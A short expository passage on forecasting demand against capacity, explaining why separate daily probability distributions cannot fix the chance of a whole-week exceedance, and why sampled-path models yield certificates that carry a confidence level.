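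Samplers have weaker guarantees, but they can be used to answer questions that the other two kinds of forecaster can't. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that separate distributions for each time step don't determine the probability of an event that depends on the whole path. Suppose the forecast gives demand a 2% chance of exceeding capacity on each of the next seven days. The chance of at least one exceedance that week is 2% if demand exceeds capacity either on all seven days or on none, and 14% if it never does so on more than one day. The daily limits alone are enough to prove, for every reading, that this chance stays below 15%. To prove that it stays below 5%, an operator has to model how the days depend on one another. If the model represents this dependence only through sampled paths, the certificate will carry a confidence level.
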